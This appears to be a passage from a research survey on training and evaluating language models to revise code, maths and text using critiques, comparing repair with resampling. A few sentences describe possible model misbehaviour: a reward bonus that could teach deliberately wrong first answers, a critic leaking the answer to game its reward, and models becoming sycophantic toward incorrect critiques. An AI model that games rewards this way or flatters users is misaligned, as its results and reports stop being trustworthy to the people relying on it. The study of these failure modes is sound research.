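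The remaining difference is in accuracy, and for the 70B model it is only four exercises, so repair has a small advantage on tasks this easy. The stronger evidence for repair comes from feedback that gives the model new information. In Yen and colleagues' programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better when it saw the failed tests than when it made fresh attempts. Some of those tests revealed a required function name, which a model writing fresh programs could only guess.

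Success also depends on the kind of error. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, the models repaired about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, which the error message identifies. They repaired about 45% of programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer, where the message usually doesn't show the cause. For these errors, a fresh attempt may work better than a repair, at least if the model is weak. Asking the model to reason about the error before fixing it also seemed to help, more so for the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models than for the 8-billion one.

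Short exercises are a poor guide to harder programming. *ICPC-Eval* is more demanding, with 118 problems from recent university contests and a score, Refine@K, that lets a model repair its solution using the results of running it. *CP-Agent* (2026) notes that the benchmark includes 12 custom judging programs for problems with several valid answers or decimal outputs. Allowing repair is closer to how people use coding models, but a comparison with fresh attempts is still needed to show that the feedback, and not just the extra attempts, improved the solutions.

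### Comments from real code reviewers

In most software projects, another developer reviews and comments on a proposed change before it becomes part of the code. These comments are harder to study than failing programs because many have nothing to do with tests, such as requests for a clearer name or a simpler structure in code that already works. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) describes the usual task, in which a model gets the code and the comment and has to produce the revision the reviewer expects.

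Researchers often grade a model's revision by comparing it with the one the developer actually made, which loses much of the convenience of grading code. The comparison can mark a good revision as wrong, because there are usually several reasonable ways to follow a comment and the developer may have made other changes at the same time.

Some failures on this task come from the comments. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) used a language model to rewrite real review comments, then gave the original and rewritten versions to the same reviser, a DeepSeek-Coder model with 6.7 billion parameters. The reviser's changes were more accurate with the rewritten comments. Since the code and the reviser stayed the same, the original wording must have caused some of the errors. The rewriting may also have helped by adding information that the reviewer had left out. Another option is to train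 a critic to write comments that are easier for a reviser to implement, but in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) this reduced the reviser's prediction error only from 0.69 to 0.68.

Companies also publish figures from everyday use, though these are easy to misread. At Google, developers addressed 7.5% of all reviewer comments by applying an edit that a model had suggested. The total includes comments for which the model offered no usable edit, so 7.5% isn't the model's success rate. At Beko, an appliance maker, developers resolved 73.8% of the comments from an automated reviewer. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026), which cites both figures, distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a discussion and fixing the problem. A developer can, for example, close a discussion without changing anything.

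*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could be due to agents not fully acting on comments, but also to worse first drafts or more cautious reviewers.

Whether comments come from people or models may also matter. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 changes proposed by coding agents. Developers accepted 68.4% of the changes that only people had reviewed and 45.2% of those that only other agents had reviewed. The paper attributes the gap to noisy comments from the reviewing agents. That fits the evidence that critiques from a weak model can do harm, but the gap may also reflect people choosing to review changes that already look promising. A fairer test would randomly assign human or model reviewers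 to the same set of changes, then check whether each revision fixed the problem that the comment described.

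## Training models to act on critiques

A model that revises badly may only lack training. For example, a little fine-tuning greatly improved Chen and colleagues' code reviser. But training can improve a model's revisions without teaching it to use critiques. The model may instead become better at the task itself, or learn to stop repeating answers that a verifier has rejected.

### Learning from better and worse attempts

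In *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a separate reviser, the *corrector*, to improve the drafts of another model, the *generator*. If *x* is the task, *y*₀ the draft and *y* the final output, the probability that the two models together produce *y* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*₀(*y*₀ | *x*) · *p*θ(*y* | *y*₀, *x*)

The first factor is the generator, which stays fixed, and the second is the corrector. The sum runs over every draft the generator might write, though in practice the generator writes one draft and the corrector revises it.

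The researchers built their training data without human-written corrections. They sampled many outputs for each task, scored them, and paired each output with others that scored higher. For arithmetic problems, which the models solved by writing short programs, a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0. They trained the corrector to write the better output when given the worse one, then added its corrections to the pool of sampled outputs.

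For each draft *y*, the chance of choosing a particular better output *y*′ as the target was proportional to

exp(α[*v*(*y*′) − *v*(*y*)] + β*s*(*y*, *y*′))

Here *v* is the score and *s* measures how similar the two outputs are. A larger α favours bigger improvements, and a larger β favours corrections that stay close to the draft. Suppose a wrong program can be paired with two correct ones, whose similarities to it are 0.9 and 0.4. If β is 4, training uses the closer one *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as often. In one of the paper's examples, a program calculates how long someone spends grooming dogs but gives the answer in minutes instead of hours, and the corrector only adds a division by 60.

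Removing the preference for close, large improvements lowered accuracy on a mixed set of arithmetic problems only slightly, from 78.2% to 77.3%. Also allowing pairs in which the second output was no better lowered it to 62.4%.

The generator and corrector in this table each have 1.3 billion parameters.

| Problems | Drafts right | After correcting every draft | After correcting only wrong drafts |
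|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 60.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Mixed arithmetic | 49.0% | 73.5% | 78.2% |
| School maths | 8.6% | 21.3% | 24.2% |

The gap between the last two columns shows how often the corrector made a correct draft wrong. On school maths the gap is 3 points, meaning the corrector broke about 35% of the correct drafts. The pairing rule probably explains this. When scores can only be 0 or 1, the first program in every pair is wrong, so the corrector is never trained to leave a correct one unchanged.

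These results involve no critiques. In a further experiment, GPT-3 saw the correct solution and either commented on the current program or labelled it "Correct", and the corrector was trained with this feedback. After five rounds, accuracy on the mixed problems was 81.8% with feedback and 74.3% without. When only wrong programs went back for correction, feedback raised accuracy by just 2.6 points, from 79.8% to 82.4%. About two thirds of the benefit therefore came from knowing which programs were already correct and should be left alone.

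### Choosing which model to train

Other early methods train a critic. *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) trains a reviser as well, while *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) trains only the critic, to help a version of GPT-3 that is left unchanged. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses no critic, only a small model that rewrites a larger model's answers.

| Method | What the reviser sees | What training favours | Protection for correct material |
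|---|---|---|---|
| Welleck and colleagues | Task, draft and sometimes a critique | Outputs with a higher score | Prefers corrections close to the draft |
| Paul and colleagues | Task, draft and critique | The known correct reasoning | The critic can end the revision |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Task, draft and critique | Revisions that resemble a reference answer | Losing correct words lowers the reward |
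| Aligner | Question and answer | Better answers to the same question | Practice at copying answers unchanged |

REFINER first trains the reviser on a small set of examples of the task, then trains it to correct faulty reasoning using short comments such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect". During this second stage, the comments come from a critic with access to the correct reasoning, but at test time they come from a trained critic without that access.

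On a set of arithmetic word problems, training a model to revise using a critic's comments raised the share of correct equations from 34.1% to 47.2% for a small model and from 46.7% to 53.8% for a larger one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques, because the reviser's training changed too. When the same critic commented on GPT-3.5's work, without further training GPT-3.5, the share of right answers rose from 67.1% to 70.6%. This smaller gain is measured against a first attempt, so a second attempt without a critique might have produced some of it.

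RL4F trains only a critic, which is less than a two-hundredth the size of GPT-3, the model that makes the revisions. The critic first learns to imitate existing critiques. Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to how many words and phrases GPT-3's revision shares with a reference answer. For example, a useful critique of a plan to put soap in a dishwasher points out that the dispenser has to be opened first. Akyürek and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 10% over other ways of producing critiques, but this figure doesn't measure improvement over revising without a critique.

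This reward sensibly defines a good critique as one that the reviser does well with. But it also rewards the critic for putting the answer into the critique, so that GPT-3 only has to copy it. The score could then rise because the critic has become better at the task, with no change in how well GPT-3 uses criticism.

Aligner uses no critiques, so its gains aren't evidence about the use of feedback either. They do support Welleck and colleagues' finding that a small model can usefully correct a much larger one. In that work, a 1.3-billion-parameter corrector raised an instruction-tuned GPT-3's score on school maths from 36.8% to 45.0%, although it revised only the wrong answers.

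### Why recorded corrections aren't enough

One way to teach self-correction is to record successful corrections and fine-tune a model on them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. After the model's first answer, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. They used the same wording every time and gave no critique of the answer.

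One set of training examples contained the model's own successful corrections. Another paired its wrong answers with correct answers written separately. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were correct, to discourage needless changes. SCoRe is the researchers' own method. The repair and break rates below are calculated from the published results.

| Training | First answer right | Right after revision | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
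|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Recorded corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Recorded corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Paired answers, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Fine-tuning could make models less likely to turn right answers into wrong ones when revising, but it barely helped them correct wrong answers. After training on paired answers, including examples where a right answer was kept, the model's revisions never changed whether an answer was right. The fine-tuned models often returned their first answer unedited.

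Models trained on paired answers also had trouble correcting their own mistakes. As training continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of drafts written by its earlier self but worse at correcting the drafts it now wrote. In programming, a model trained on paired programs repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when each model revised its own work, the pair-trained model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2 points.

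Reinforcement learning removes this mismatch because the model is trained on drafts it has just written. By itself, though, it leads to another kind of inaction, because the model can earn full reward in training by getting its first answer right and repeating it, which teaches it little about correcting mistakes.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The model can't simply improve its first answer and repeat it, so it has to learn to change answers. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

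bonus = α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, a second answer earns 3 for repairing a mistake, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for spoiling a right answer. Of the methods described so far, this has the most direct penalty for breaking correct material.

The bonus could teach a model to get its first answer wrong, because a mistake followed by a repair earns a total of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. There is no sign that this happened, since the first answer was right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

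Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points, moving second answers from 11.2 points less accurate than first answers to 4.4 points more accurate. Nearly all of that gain, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Reinforcement learning on single answers is a more demanding comparison. It reached 61.8% on the first attempt, while SCoRe reached 64.4% after revision, a difference of only 13 problems out of 500.

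Self-correction outperformed resampling. With 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all the solutions were written from scratch and by 10.5 points when half were revisions. However, the models were trained for only one round of revision and are now several generations old.

### Practising with a teacher

Newer work lets the model practise with someone else's critiques. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* describes a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that trained in conversations with a teacher and did better on new kinds of problem. The model attempts a mathematics problem and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the teacher, which can see the solution, comments without revealing it, and the model tries again. The model earns a reward of 1 if it solves the problem within the allowed number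 of turns and 0 otherwise.

The teacher can be a copy of the same model, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution. Teachers sometimes reveal too much, but automatic checks in the paper's initial tests flagged this in only 0.3% of cases.

*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same method on Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model. The model was trained on 2,000 olympiad problems with up to four turns each, and later solutions received less reward. In testing, it continued to benefit from feedback for up to ten turns. Training on either mathematics or programming also improved its use of feedback in the other subject.

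Reinforcement learning worked better than fine-tuning on transcripts of successful conversations, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. A stronger teacher helped at test time, but using one during training made little difference. Developers can therefore set up the training without a better model to provide the critiques.

To control for the amount of training, Cook and colleagues also trained another copy of the model on single answers, with four times as many attempts per problem as in their usual single-answer training. It did about as well on the first answer but fell further behind as the conversation went on.

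The skill carried over to a different kind of conversation, in which a user reveals a maths problem piece by piece. The original model solved 62.7% of these problems, the copy trained on single answers 63.7%, and the copy trained with a teacher 69.9%. All three solved at least 92% when given the whole problem at the start.

The Gemini model was also tested on ten tasks that involve several turns but no teacher. Its average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7, with large gains in solving mazes and sorting words into groups. Its score on code editing, the task most like revising a draft, fell from 21.3 to 18.7. Training on single answers lowered that score further, to 12.2, so practice with a teacher may have limited the harm from additional mathematics training, even though it didn't improve the model's editing.

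Neither method penalises a model for changing a right answer to a wrong one, because a conversation ends as soon as the answer is right. When a critique concerns one paragraph of a long report, a reward for the final answer alone is unlikely to teach the model to leave the rest intact. Zhu and colleagues' code model made smaller repairs only after they penalised it for unnecessary edits.

### Whether the critique is doing the work

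Some of the gain from a conversation with a teacher comes from the extra attempts. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) measured how much, without training any models. It tested 13 open-weight models on four kinds of problem, with up to ten attempts each. In one condition, the models saw only their earlier attempts. In the others, they also received critiques written by themselves or by another model. The table shows the average gain over the first attempt, in percentage points. The last column uses whichever critic worked best for each reviser.

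| Problems | No critiques | Own critiques | Best critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | +20.7 | +24.7 | +36.9 |
| Competitive programming | +17.8 | +23.8 | +35.1 |
| Linguistics puzzles | +7.6 | +9.1 | +17.6 |
| Visual puzzles | +11.6 | +17.1 | +23.1 |

When the models retried without critiques, they gained 43% to 56% as much as they did with the best critic. The true share may be somewhat higher, because choosing the best critic after seeing the results tends to overstate the gain from critiques.

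The two teacher-training papers partly deal with this by giving models trained on single answers the same teacher and the same number of attempts, so extra attempts alone can't explain the difference. But training may have changed how the models use those attempts. The original Gemini model sometimes repeated a rejected answer word for word, so a version that had learned only to try something different would also do better. The clearest test would replace the teacher's comments with "That's wrong, try again" and measure how much of the trained model's advantage remained. Neither paper includes this test in its main results.

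The reward doesn't prevent a model from learning to ignore critiques. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that ordinary multi-turn training could still be run if the feedback were meaningless. Their own methods train models to do without critiques later.

Cook and colleagues measured the probability their model gave to the correct answer after each of a teacher's comments. In a version fine-tuned on successful conversations, that probability rose as the conversation went on, while in the original model it followed no clear trend. This suggests that the fine-tuned version was using the teacher's comments, though the rise could also have come from better use of its own failed attempts.

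One result with the Gemini method is harder to interpret because it leaves open how much the trained models depend on what a critique says. The researchers trained a version to predict the teacher's comments as well as respond to them, then let it criticise itself without seeing the solution. It did better than a model that received comments from a teacher who had the solution. The researchers conclude that the model had acquired the teacher's ability to spot mistakes.

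A control during training gives clearer evidence that critiques can help. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* combines critiques with other attempts at the same task to produce better revisions for training. Removing the critiques lowered performance by 18.9% on open-ended tasks, 4.9% on mathematics and 3.6% on instruction following. Removing the other attempts lowered it by 12.2%, 6.6% and 2.0% respectively. On mathematics, the other attempts helped slightly more than the critiques. This may be because a failed solution often contains a usable step, whereas a failed piece of writing may show less about what the reader wanted.

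Some methods reward the revision itself more directly. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model on both its first draft and the revision it writes after receiving a judge's feedback. This trains the model to use feedback and also improves its first drafts.

Training the reviser seems worthwhile even if its current benefits are uncertain. Cupiał and colleagues found that gains from feedback depended much more on which model revised than on which model wrote the critiques. Skill at the task didn't predict these gains well. GPT-OSS-120B usually got more first answers right than Gemma 4 31B, but Gemma gained more from feedback on three of the four kinds of problem and ended with more right answers on all four.

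### Learning from critics who are always right

The teachers in these conversations have the solution and comment only on wrong answers, so a model in training almost never benefits from rejecting a critique. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning (2026)* warns that training on critiques and revisions can teach a model to follow incorrect critiques too. According to the paper on the Gemini method, greater responsiveness could also encourage sycophancy.

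Neither teacher-training paper tests this in its main results. Adding unjustified critiques of correct answers to the training data might help, as combined training often did for Ma and colleagues.

Another option is to make the critiques more reliable before they affect the text. In *CriticGEC*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for Chinese grammar correction, where a model should fix the errors in a sentence and leave everything else alone. They trained an 8-billion-parameter critic to compare a sentence with an attempted correction and point out remaining errors, unnecessary changes and incorrect fixes.

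The training data came from a larger model that could see the correct sentence. The researchers kept a critique only if a reviser that followed it produced exactly that sentence. This filter resembles RL4F's reward in judging critiques by the reviser's success, but it rejects a critique if the reviser makes even one unnecessary edit.

The experiment has unusually complete controls. The reviser is Qwen3-8B, which has no grammar training and revises once. *Precision* is the share of its edits that are right, and *recall* is the share of the necessary edits that it makes. F₀.₅ combines the two, giving precision more weight.

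| Critic | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 11.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.4 | 8.4 | 15.9 |
| CriticGEC, verdict only | 20.1 | 14.1 | 18.5 |
| CriticGEC, full critique | 47.6 | 42.2 | 46.4 |

The full critique raised the score by 27 points, and almost none of this gain came from making another attempt or learning that the correction was wrong, so the critique's content mattered. But much of that content was knowledge the reviser lacked. When the researchers trained the reviser on grammar correction instead, it scored 52.5 without a critique, and a critique added only two points.

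To guard against bad advice, the system can collect several critiques of the same attempt and have the reviser follow each one separately. Software then breaks the revisions into individual edits and keeps only those that appear in more than half of them. With four critiques, an edit must appear in at least three revisions. If three revisions of the flatmate summary changed the deposit from £400 to £500 and only the fourth deleted the rent, the final version would include the new deposit and keep the rent.

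For the untrained reviser, using four critiques instead of one raised precision from 47.6 to 54.8 and lowered recall from 42.2 to 40.0. For the trained reviser, precision rose from 57.0 to 59.7 and recall fell by less than a point. The vote works as intended, but it requires edits to match exactly in position and wording, so it suits corrections of a few characters better than revisions of prose, where two good revisions may add the same fact in different words.

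The system can also repeat the cycle of critique and revision. This catches some errors that the first critique missed, but the text doesn't always reach a stable version. In one case, the critic repeatedly generated instructions to switch between "a foundation for" and "a safeguard for", although either was acceptable.

Combining the vote with repeated rounds raised the trained reviser's score from 52.5 to 56.9, but required generating about four times as much text. The researchers don't report results for a vote among corrections written without critiques, so part of this gain may come from having more versions to compare. On a separate test, the full system scored 61.7, just above the 61.3 of a rival method that used no critiques. The rival reached 65.0 when it wrote 16 corrections and a scoring model picked the best, though this took much more computation.
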